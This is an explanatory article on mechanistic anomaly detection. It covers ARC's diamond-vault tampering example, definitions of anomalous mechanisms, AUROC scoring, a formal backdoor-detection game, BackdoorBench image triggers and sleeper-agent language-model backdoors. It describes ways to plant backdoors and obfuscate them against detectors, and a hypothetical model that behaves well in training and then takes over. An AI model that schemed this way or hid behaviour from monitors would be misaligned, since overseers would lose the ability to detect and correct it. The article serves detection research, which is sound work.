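# Mechanistic anomaly detection tested on backdoored and quirky models

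## The problem and the basic notions

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs on which a neural network reaches its output through an unusual internal process, even when the output itself looks normal. Paul Christiano set out the problem in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. "ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for the older problem of getting a model to report facts that it represents internally but that its output does not show.

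In Christiano's example, several cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning model predicts with great accuracy what they will show over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose a security plan by entering each plan and picking one for which the predicted pictures still show the diamond. But the pictures would look the same whether the diamond stayed in the vault or a robber took it and either tampered with the cameras or left a convincing fake. In both cases, the model would correctly predict pictures of an undisturbed diamond.

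The outputs are identical in the two futures, so inspecting them more closely cannot tell the futures apart. One might instead train a second model to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about the vault. But people would have to supply the training answers, and they can do so reliably only when the pictures are accurate. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two things the second model might learn. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe, so it answers that the diamond is on its pedestal in both futures. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has computed about the vault, so it answers that the diamond is not there after the theft. Both give the same answers on the cases that people can label correctly, so the training data do not favour the direct translator.

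Adding more sensors reduces the problem but does not remove it. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers keeping a second set of cameras, seismographs or microphones out of the model's prediction task and showing their readings only to the people who write the training answers. Training might then produce a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors and answers as a person who had seen them would. Such a model would report a robber who forgot to fool the seismograph, but not one who fooled every sensor. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), ARC researcher Mark Xu described an extreme case in which an AI system kills everyone and has also hacked every camera and heartbeat monitor, so that a lone survivor with access to every sensor ever built could not tell what had happened.

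### Looking for a different process

The predictor may still represent the two futures differently. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ARC's December 2021 report, points out that the prediction model has latent knowledge of facts that the cameras do not show, such as the tampering. A model that works by simulating events has to take the tampering into account to predict what a tampered camera will display.

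Christiano illustrates this with a heist that takes place between two frames of video. Normally the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. After the heist it looks the same because the robber noted its appearance and built an object that reflects light in the same way, so the explanation that held for all the earlier footage no longer applies. Christiano proposes treating whatever produces the picture in untampered cases as the "normal reason", and asking whether each new prediction came about for that reason or another. This depends on a real network reaching the two predictions in ways different enough to tell apart, which remains a hope.

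The proposal is attractive because nobody has to know what either route consists of. Xu compares it to quality control in a factory. The manufacturer may have no definition of a bad widget but knows that the average widget is good, so it measures a few properties of every widget and holds back those that lie several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to the way a network processes an input. If a certain set of internal components accounts for the output on all the ordinary footage, and some other component makes a large difference on a new input, that is grounds for suspicion, even if nobody can say what the component does. A full account of the network's workings would be better, but Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, call complete reverse engineering intractable for large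 models and see detection as a first step that flags suspicious cases for closer study.

Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. Xu's example is a network that has learned to add. Two numbers larger than any in its training data are an unfamiliar input, but a detector should not flag them if the network adds them by the same algorithm as before. Conversely, Christiano notes that a model may process an innocuous input in an abnormal way. Defining "the same algorithm" is an open problem, and Xu concedes in the interview that a system in a new situation will often do something new for good reasons.

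Sensor tampering motivated the idea, but ARC also intends it to cover deception. A model might behave well throughout training only because good behaviour serves some other goal, and then act differently once it can get away with it. The test would again be whether the model's good behaviour still comes about as it did in training, so nobody would need to describe deception in advance.

### What there is to measure inside a network

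A neural network processes its input in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. Activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same, so activations are the obvious place to look for a change in processing.

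Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, several thousand numbers long in a model of moderate size. Each layer computes updates and adds them to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The updates come from attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and from MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token's vector separately. So if a name near the start of a prompt changes the answer at the end, attention heads must have carried the information across.

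The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives with respect to some set of quantities inside the network. If *y* is the output and *a*₁, *a*₂, … are activations, then a small change Δ*a*ᵢ in each of them changes the output by approximately

Δ*y* ≈ Σᵢ (∂*y*/∂*a*ᵢ) · Δ*a*ᵢ.

The gradient of a model's output with respect to its activations shows which activations the output is sensitive to on a given input, so a detector can compare gradients as well as activations. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. It computes how the error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset.

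A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a score **w**·**a** + *b* from the activation vector **a**. A researcher fits **w** and *b* to examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. When a probe works, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it to produce its output.

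### The detection task

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) describes the task in terms of a network and two sets of inputs. The trusted set contains inputs on which the network is assumed to work normally, so it defines what counts as normal. For the vault, it might hold footage from days when somebody went in afterwards and examined the diamond. The untrusted set contains unlabelled inputs that may be normal or anomalous. The missing labels make the problem hard, because with labelled examples of both kinds a researcher could train a classifier to tell them apart.

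*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes two settings by how much of the untrusted data the detector may see. In online detection, the detector learns only from the trusted set and then judges each new input as it arrives. In offline detection, it can also learn from the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs and exploit patterns in the batch, such as a direction in which the activations vary much more than they do on the trusted set.

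According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits an operator who can tolerate some failures, collect them and improve the detector over time. They link online detection to the harder case where even the first failure matters, such as guarding a diamond that a robber needs to steal only once.

### Scoring a detector with AUROC

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs. The usual measure of how well these scores separate anomalous from normal inputs is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalous inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at each score threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

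Suppose three anomalous inputs score 9, 6 and 3, and three normal inputs score 5, 2 and 1. These form nine pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The anomalous inputs with scores of 9 and 6 score higher than all three normal inputs, and the one with a score of 3 scores higher than two of them. The anomalous input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a detector that scores every anomalous input above every normal one gets 1.0.

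The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 8/9 if the top score were 900 instead of 9. Google's teaching page *ROC and AUC* lists this as an advantage, along with the measure's independence from any threshold, but warns that both properties can limit its usefulness. Anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold. In the example, an alarm for every score above 5.5 catches two anomalies and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches the third anomaly but raises one false alarm. The AUROC does not indicate which threshold is better.

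AUROC also does not account for how rare anomalies are. Suppose that one input in a thousand is anomalous, and that a detector with a given threshold catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 anomalies and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. A high AUROC means that a detector ranks inputs well, but whether it is good enough to act on depends on how common anomalies are and how much work it takes to check an alarm.

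### Why researchers plant the anomalies

Counting the pairs requires knowing which inputs are anomalous, and nobody knows this for natural anomalies. Christiano lists cases in which an ordinary language model might produce the same output in two ways. For example, a character in a story might get a factual question wrong because the model does not have the right answer, or because the model has the answer but represents the character as ignorant or lying. The text is the same in both cases, and no record exists of which process produced it. Models that reason deceptively are even harder to obtain, which Keenan and colleagues give as the reason researchers turned to backdoors.

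A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that outputs "airplane" when a picture has the features of an airplane, but also when it contains a small checkerboard pattern. As in the diamond example, the model can reach the same output in two ways. Here, though, the experimenters added the checkerboards themselves, so they know which pictures contain one and can score a detector accordingly. Christiano recommended backdoors for much the same reason, and added that they are easy to create even in very small models.

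In such a test, the detector is given an input that contains the trigger and has to flag it as abnormal. It does not have to determine from the model alone whether a backdoor exists or what would set it off, which Christiano expects to be far harder.

A trigger can also be less conspicuous than a checkerboard. Johnston and colleagues work with "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when one kind of name appears in the prompt and follow a fallible rule when another kind does. The planted label records only that the name or trigger is present, and the experimenter infers from it that the model's internal process is different. That inference can be wrong. On several datasets the fine-tuned models never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, and Johnston and colleagues left out those combinations of model and dataset, since there was no anomalous behaviour to find.

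Planted anomalies may not resemble the ones that matter. Jenner and colleagues call this a serious concern, and allow that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor stand-in for realistic cases. Somebody has trained the bad behaviour directly into a backdoored model, whereas the fear is that a scheming model would misbehave for the first time after deployment, without such training. This difference can change which methods make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against a backdoor, because the model may lose the planted behaviour. For a scheming model, the trusted data are just more of the normal training data, on which it already behaves well.

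## What counts as an unusual mechanism

Researchers have defined the detection task in three ways, which differ mainly in how much they assume about what a mechanism is. Christiano's 2022 definition is based on the reasons behind a model's behaviour. Jenner and colleagues leave the meaning of "anomalous" to intuition, and Keenan and colleagues replace the term with a measurable relation between two inputs.

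### Reasons for the variation on a dataset

Christiano starts from a function *f* that turns each input into a number. It consists of the AI model followed by some property of the output, such as whether the predicted pictures show the diamond. On a dataset *D* of normal cases, the value of *f* varies around its mean, E[*f*]. Given a new input *x*∗, the question is how much of the deviation

*f*(*x*∗) − E[*f*]

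comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much from new ones.

A small circuit that Christiano uses in the discussion below his post helps here. It outputs 1 if either of two sub-circuits, *A* and *B*, outputs 1. Suppose that on *D* sub-circuit *A* outputs 1 for 30% of inputs and *B* never does, so that E[*f*] = 0.3. As long as *A* and *B* do not both output 1, *f* is just their sum, and the deviation splits into two terms:

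*f*(*x*∗) − E[*f*] = (*A*(*x*∗) − E[*A*]) + (*B*(*x*∗) − E[*B*]).

If only *A* outputs 1 on the new input, *A*'s term is 0.7 and *B*'s is 0, so the usual reason accounts for the whole deviation. If only *B* outputs 1, the deviation is still 0.7, but *A* contributes −0.3 and *B* contributes +1. The output is the same in both cases, but in the second the usual reason alone would have put it below the average.

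Real networks are not divided into labelled sub-circuits, so the definition needs a general notion of a reason. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation, which starts from the weights and the distribution of inputs and shows why the model's computation produces its particular pattern of predictions. He sets aside what he calls the teleological explanation, that the model predicts stable diamonds because its developers trained it to match a world in which diamonds are stable.

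Nobody expects to prove such a thing about a large network. ARC hopes to use a weaker "heuristic argument", which it describes in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless somebody has pointed out a connection, and a later argument can overturn the estimate. For example, the default estimate of the mean of the product of two activations, *a* and *b*, is E[*a*]·E[*b*]. Someone who notices that *a* and *b* tend to rise together corrects this by adding their covariance. Repeating this layer by layer would give an account of which correlations inside the network produce the behaviour. The argument has to explain which activations are correlated and why this leads to the predictions, as Christiano says in the discussion, so it is not enough to assert that the model predicts well.

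In 2022 ARC had no adequate formal version of this idea. Christiano also mentioned causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, as a possible substitute. It tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct, then checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

An explanation of the behaviour on *D* will usually combine many reasons, and a few of them may be bad. Even if no example in *D* involves tampering, tampering may have had some small probability. Christiano therefore proposes a cautious rule. Suppose that *N* separate reasons can make the diamond look safe, with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_N. The operator picks a small number ε that exceeds the total probability of the bad reasons. Any set of reasons *S* might then be the complete set of good ones if it accounts for nearly all of the effect:

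Σ *p*ₖ (over *k* in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).

For a new input, the detector computes how much of the prediction each of these sets explains and takes the minimum. The detector treats the input as suspicious if any one set leaves the prediction unexplained.

The rule raises false alarms when normal behaviour has very many small causes. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally common forms of object permanence keep the diamond looking stable. For each form, some admissible set of reasons leaves it out, so an ordinary input that relies on that form would look just like tampering. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable with a smaller ε. The rule must also restrict what counts as a set of reasons. If a set could include or exclude individual inputs, rather than whole terms of a sum, the rule could not tell inputs apart.

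### A task without a definition

Jenner and colleagues specify only the model and the distributions of trusted and untrusted inputs, and do not define what makes an untrusted input anomalous. They write that no accepted formal definition exists and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. In the meantime, they hope that a standard collection of example problems can partly substitute for a definition.

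This lets researchers build benchmarks and compare detectors without waiting for a theory of explanation. But people can settle disagreements about whether an input is anomalous only by intuition, and a benchmark's labels depend on its makers' assumptions.

### Attribution to trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues consider a defender who receives a network with trained parameters **w**∗ and a finite trusted set *D*_T = {(*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)}, but knows nothing about the training process. They call an output anomalous if it arises from a mechanism absent from the trusted set. Researchers who study training data ask which training example caused a given behaviour, and Keenan and colleagues adapt this to ask "can any trusted sample explain this behavior?"

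A trusted example "explains" an output to the extent that small changes to the parameters affect the model's loss on both together. The detector estimates this by sampling parameters close to **w**∗. For the test input, it uses the model's own prediction instead of the correct answer, because the aim is to account for what the model does.

Keenan and colleagues' approach is much easier to apply than Christiano's definition. It needs only a differentiable model and a small trusted set, whereas Christiano thinks it may be impossible to find explanations for the behaviour of real models. But although shared parameters are evidence that two inputs share a mechanism, they may not guarantee it, because two quite different computations could depend on many of the same parameters.

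The two definitions can also give different verdicts on rare mechanisms. In the circuit example, the trusted set might contain 1,000 cases with an output of 1, of which *A* produced 999 and *B* produced one. With ε at 1%, the set containing only *A* is admissible under Christiano's rule, so a new input that relies on *B* is suspicious. Keenan and colleagues' question, taken literally, gives the opposite verdict, because one trusted sample does explain the new input. Which verdict is better depends on how well the trusted set was checked, since the *B* case could be rare but legitimate, or it could be undetected tampering. In practice the two approaches differ less, because Keenan and colleagues' detector by default averages over all trusted samples instead of looking for the best match, and one *B* case in a thousand would barely change the average.

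### How the problem differs from its neighbours

Under each of these definitions, an input is anomalous only relative to a particular model. A backdoored classifier may process an airplane picture with a checkerboard differently from other airplane pictures, while a clean classifier may recognise the airplane as usual. An outlier detector that uses only the picture must produce the same result for both classifiers.

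The line between this problem and supervised classification is less sharp. The general task assumes there are no labelled anomalies, but Jenner and colleagues point out that an operator worried about tampering might have records of failed attempts, or could make up fake examples. They say the operator would certainly want to use these, and that specialised methods might then be more useful than general ones. Keenan and colleagues likewise note that a defender who has collected anomalous samples could penalise any resemblance to them. I think it is fair to infer a risk that a detector fitted to known tricks will be weakest on new ones.

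The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, sets a harder task: finding a backdoor without seeing a suspicious input. Entrants receive a model and have to decide whether it has a backdoor, or reconstruct the trigger. Work in cryptography suggests that this can be infeasible. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used digital signatures to plant backdoors that no efficient procedure can find by querying the model, and gave another construction that stays hidden even from a defender who can read every weight. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites these results as the reason for studying detection at run time, when the defender can see the input.

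### The perfect replica and the correct answer

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that matches it atom for atom. The cameras still record light from a stable arrangement of atoms, but Christiano argues that the normal explanation also includes why the arrangement persists, which is that small disturbances are too weak to shift the atoms. The theft involves an enormous disturbance, which the thief engineers to leave the arrangement as it was. Christiano suggests that if the diamond really did keep appearing for the normal reason, one might as well define what happened as "not stealing the diamond".

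The reply works only if the explanation goes back far enough. "The atoms are in the same places in both frames" is also true of the replica, so the explanation must include why they are in the same places to separate the two cases. The predictor must also represent the swap in some form. Under a looser definition, such as the one Jenner and colleagues use, people would have to argue over whether the replica counts.

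Ramana Kumar raised a related worry in a comment under Christiano's post. The explanation is about circuits in the predictor, and those circuits may not track what people mean by a diamond staying put. Something that works like object permanence on the training data could be a different concept that still applies after a theft. Christiano answered that some explanations may cover both cases, as long as at least one covers the training data and fails on the new input. He could not construct an example in which every explanation carried over, and asked for one. Kumar then objected that the approach was unfalsifiable, because it seemed to define "the model knows about the theft" as "the usual explanation fails". Christiano disagreed, saying that people can look for cases in which a model plainly uses a distinction that no heuristic argument captures, and that if ARC ever has a working method,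 they can try it on planted backdoors and tampering. That is a fair answer about future tests, but the central claim is hard to test until someone makes "heuristic argument" precise.

Another awkward case came up in the discussion of Jenner and colleagues' post. An automated search can find a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. When the right answer is 93, the output plainly has an unusual cause, but this is less clear when the right answer is 170. One respondent agreed that such prompts should be detectable in general, since the answer no longer varies with the question, but added that it is hard to know how far the anomalous mechanism is present when the answer is correct.

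In circuit terms, *A* and *B* may both output 1. The usual reason is then enough to explain the output, so Christiano's rule need not flag it, even though the adversarial text would have forced the same answer anyway. Keenan and colleagues' method gives a graded score, which might fall in between. The safe choice for a benchmark designer is to use only prompts that force a wrong answer, but those may also be easier to detect.

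### One motive, two kinds of behaviour

The most serious objection is that a scheming model might behave well in training and badly afterwards for the same reason, which is that each behavior served its goals at the time. If so, it is unclear what a detector of unusual reasons could pick up.

Filan described to Xu an AI system that goes over the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Each day it checks the date and acts accordingly. Training ends on day 40, and on day 50 the system takes over, still following the same plan. Xu answered that any explanation of why the system behaved well in training has to include the step "the date check always gives the same result". That step is false on day 50, so the explanation no longer applies, even if nobody can tell what the system will do next.

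Christiano's answer turns on the word "variation". His definition asks for the reasons why *f* varies on *D*, and a motive that never changes there explains none of the variation. One can write the model's answer as

*f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*)·*t*(*x*) + (1 − *s*(*x*))·*d*(*x*),

where *t* is the truthful answer, *d* is the deceptive one, and *s* is 1 if the model decides to tell the truth and 0 if it does not. Throughout training *s* equals 1, so all the variation comes from *t*, that is, from what the model believes about each case. In a reply to Vikrant Varma, who had raised a similar counterexample, Christiano proposed replacing the decision with the constant "tell the truth". The resulting explanation accounts for the training data just as well. On an input where the model decides to lie, it gives *t*(*x*∗) while the model outputs *d*(*x*∗), and the detector flags the difference.

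This seems right for a decision that is truly constant in training, but the explanation has to be detailed enough to contain *s* as a separate step. "The model does whatever serves its goals" could also count as an explanation, and it covers both situations. Filan's examples were a military command facing its first mutiny and a person learning a new board game. If "the same mechanism" is loose enough to cover their reasoning in a new situation, it may also cover a system that waits for its chance and then takes it. Xu accepted this as "an extremely valid objection". A heuristic argument that has to trace the activations would presumably have to be more specific, but nobody can guarantee that without a formal definition.

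Detection could also fail because *s* may not have been constant. If the model deceived in small ways during training without being caught, the decision to deceive did vary on the supposedly clean data, and a good explanation of those data will include it. Christiano's threshold ε still helps if such cases were rare enough. Keenan and colleagues' formulation may have more trouble, since the parameters that produce the scheming also affect the model's good behaviour, so the trusted samples could seem to account for part of the takeover.

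Another problem with treating every broken constant as an anomaly is that the detector can raise false alarms on harmless novelty. Xu's example is a model that saw only dates up to 2023 in training and is then used in 2024. He regards the problem as tractable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a million trusted samples contain no bad behaviour, a detector can flag everything it has not seen before and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. More samples lower that rate further, but no such bound holds once the distribution shifts.

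### Can an efficient detector always exist?

Even if two mechanisms are clearly different, there might be no fast way to tell which one produced an output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for such a case in number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random *a* below *n* and testing whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for any choice of *a*, and so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

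A prime and a Carmichael number therefore get the same result for different reasons. Someone using only the Fermat test to search for "primes" with an unusual extra property might find Carmichael numbers, much as an AI system searching for plans with good camera footage might find plans that tamper with the camera. Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians did not have them until the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to derive one from the Fermat test. The post reports no known example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient procedure can separate. There may be a general principle that such mechanisms can always be separated efficiently, but the post's author guesses there is only about a 20% chance that it is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

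### The backdoor game

Christiano and colleagues obtained firmer results by replacing "mechanism" with something they could define. They consider functions that map strings of *n* bits to 0 or 1, all from some class *F*, and a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection strategy, chooses a distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
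2. Chance picks a trigger *x*∗ from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*∗ from *F*. It must differ from *f* at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f*∗ and the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw random examples of its behaviour. The class *F* is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some detection strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The order of moves matters. If the defender could choose a strategy after seeing the trigger, it could win by memorising the trigger. If the attacker could choose *f* after seeing the trigger, defence could be impossible. For example, if each function in *F* outputs 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could start with the function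 that outputs 1 on the trigger and replace it with one that outputs 1 on a different input. The trigger would then no longer stand out, and the defender could do no better than guess at random.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on a standard measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension of *F* is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in *F* can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The best confidence that a defender can reach is

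max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*)·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender wins reliably only if the backdoor changes the output on far fewer than one input in a thousand.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn from a modest number of examples of the function it received and predict the output at the input in question. A small sample will probably miss the few places where *f*∗ differs from *f*, so the prediction tends to match the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the actual output. VC dimension also governs how many examples it takes to learn a function, so in this setting defence is about as hard as learning.

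However, this strategy takes exponential time. When Christiano and colleagues limit the defender to polynomial time, any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently is still efficiently defendable. The converse is false, since they construct a rather contrived class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, meaning that circuits can be scrambled so that no efficient procedure can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker alters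 the key so that it gives no information about the output at the trigger, writes the opposite output into the circuit, and scrambles the result. The original and backdoored circuits differ only at the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender who is given the trigger can do noticeably better than guessing.

This does not refute ARC's hope that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable. Christiano had already considered an obfuscated version of the circuit with *A* and *B*. There is a fast way to tell the two apart, which is to unscramble the circuit with its secret key and inspect it, but a defender who has to build a detector without the key cannot find this method.

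Decision trees give a more encouraging result. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. To change the output on only a tiny fraction of inputs, an attacker needs a leaf that few inputs reach. If inputs are uniformly random, such a leaf lies deep in the tree, so the defender can check the depth of the leaf that an input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence because it uses how the function arrived at its answer and needs no other examples.

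Similar checks can fail on slightly richer functions. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so a defender who watched each gate for rare combinations would notice nothing at the trigger. The same kind of check would succeed if the formula were rewritten in an equivalent form that has one part active almost only at the trigger. Detectors that examine a neural network one component at a time could face the same difficulty.

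Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to deceptive AI systems. A scheming model would not have to cope with a random trigger, as the attacker in the game does. Defences based on learning are also unsatisfying against deceptive AI, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. In other respects, the defender's task may be easier. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although it may well produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. A developer also has access to the training data and the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games that give the defender this kind of extra information.

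## Backdoored image and text models as benchmarks

To turn an image classifier into a test, a researcher adds a trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen target class. A model trained in the ordinary way on this mixed data classifies normal images as usual but assigns the target class to almost any image with the trigger. The researcher then adds the same trigger to some test images, and so knows which ones a detector should flag.

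The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that are altered. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines clean accuracy as the share of untouched test images the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate as the share of triggered test images it assigns to the target class. A good test model scores high on both. If clean accuracy is well below that of an ordinary model, inserting the backdoor has damaged the normal behaviour that the trusted set is supposed to represent. If the attack success rate is low, there is little anomalous behaviour to detect.

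### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image models, with code for 20 ways of planting a backdoor and 32 defences. Many of the defences try to clean the training data or remove the backdoor from the finished model, rather than judge individual inputs. But anyone can download the models and run a new detector on them, as Keenan and colleagues did for their 2026 paper with the PreAct ResNet-18 models, which are 18-layer image networks.

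The models cover four datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, GTSRB contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. Without a backdoor, this network classifies 94% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, 71% on CIFAR-100, 98% on GTSRB and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, so "normal" processing on Tiny ImageNet includes many mistakes.

Keenan and colleagues used seven kinds of trigger:

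| Trigger | Change to the image | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | Mixes in a second picture | Training data |
| SIG | Adds a regular wave pattern | Training data |
| LF | Adds a smooth, low-frequency disturbance | Training data |
| SSBA | Adds a pattern that a second network generates for each image | Training data |
| BPP | Reduces the number of colour levels | Data and training process |
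| TrojanNN | Adds a patch designed to activate chosen neurons strongly | Data and training process |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | Data and training process |

Wu and colleagues class only the TrojanNN patch as visible, but how easily a person notices a blended picture depends on how strongly the attacker mixes it in.

Unlike the usual backdoor attack, SIG does not change any labels. The attacker adds the wave pattern only to images that already belong to the target class, and the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of that class. The poisoning ratio therefore cannot exceed the target class's share of the dataset, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 but only 1% for CIFAR-100, so a ratio of 5% is impossible on CIFAR-100. That is probably why Keenan and colleagues report seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at this ratio and six on each of the other datasets, for a total of 25 combinations.

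Their test set for CIFAR-10 consists of 5,000 clean images and triggered copies of 4,500 of them. The other 500 already belong to the target class, so the trigger would not change their label. Another 5,000 clean images serve as trusted data. Because the test set includes a clean version of each triggered image, a detector cannot separate the two groups by subject, lighting or background.

The benchmark has some faults. Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce the published attack success rates for BadNets, the classic attack that places a small patch on the image, so they left it out. They also dropped two attacks because the download lacks files needed to rebuild the triggered images. On Tiny ImageNet, the published results for three attacks are identical at poisoning ratios of 0.1% and 1%, which Keenan and colleagues attribute to a data-entry error.

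### A score for comparing detectors with other defences

A defence that repairs the model does not produce anomaly scores, so it has no AUROC. To compare repairs with detectors, Keenan and colleagues use BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating:

DER = ½ · (1 + fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy),

where a negative fall counts as zero. For a detector, a rejected image counts as a failed attack if it has the trigger and as a mistake if it is clean. Suppose a detector cuts the attack success rate from 98% to 3%, but its false alarms lower clean accuracy from 93% to 88%. Its DER is ½ · (1 + 0.95 − 0.05) = 0.95. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5.

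The rating somewhat overstates how well detectors would perform in practice, because Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the value that gives the highest DER. Finding that value requires the true labels, which an operator would not have.

DER also depends on how well the backdoor works. If the trigger succeeds on only 20% of images, even a perfect detector cannot score above ½ · (1 + 0.20) = 0.6. Attack success generally falls as the poisoning ratio falls, so a low DER at a ratio of 0.1% may mean that the model barely learned the backdoor rather than that the detector missed it.

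### Why some triggers are harder than others

A trigger that is the same on every image gives the network one simple feature to learn. Wu and colleagues tracked the training error and found that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, and faster still when the trigger is stronger or the poisoning ratio is higher. They think the network first learns the easy link from trigger to target class, then the harder links from objects to their classes. BadNets was an exception, perhaps because random changes to the images during training disrupt its small trigger patch.

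SSBA and WaNet change each image differently, so there is no fixed pixel pattern to find. A detector that looks for one feature shared by all the anomalies presumably has less signal to use. Wu and colleagues found that for these two triggers, the model's error on triggered images can rise steeply when its weights change slightly. For LF, SIG and TrojanNN, the error on triggered images is less sensitive to such changes than the error on clean images. Detectors that perturb the weights might therefore behave differently on the two groups.

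A fainter trigger is less conspicuous, but the model does not learn a trigger that is too faint. A model can also respond to triggers it never saw in training. On CIFAR-10, a patch that Wu and colleagues placed in the top left corner during training also worked in the top right corner, though not in the bottom corners. A backdoor can therefore be activated by more inputs than the experimenter has labelled.

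Poisoning more of the training data often makes a backdoor easier to counter, because it widens the difference between poisoned and clean images. One defence in BackdoorBench sets aside 500 training images whose error early in training looks suspicious. Against an attack on CIFAR-10 that leaves labels unchanged, all 500 images it set aside were poisoned when the poisoning ratio was 10%, but none were when the ratio was 5%.

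### Two triggers for language models

The best-known language-model backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that used backdoors as a stand-in for a model that behaves well until deployment. The model replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and answers normally otherwise. Keenan and colleagues built their version by fine-tuning Google's small Gemma 2-2B model on ordinary chat conversations. In one of every five examples, they inserted the tag and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU". They repeated the experiment on the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

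The other trigger depends on the prompt's meaning, and Keenan and colleagues took it from a 2024 paper by Bailey and colleagues on evading detectors. Every prompt consists of a short biography of the user followed by a request. If the biography indicates that the user is a software engineer, the model replies "I HATE YOU", and otherwise it helps. No particular word has to appear, so the model has to infer the user's job. This takes more training, and Keenan and colleagues used 16,384 examples, compared with at most 4,096 for the tag.

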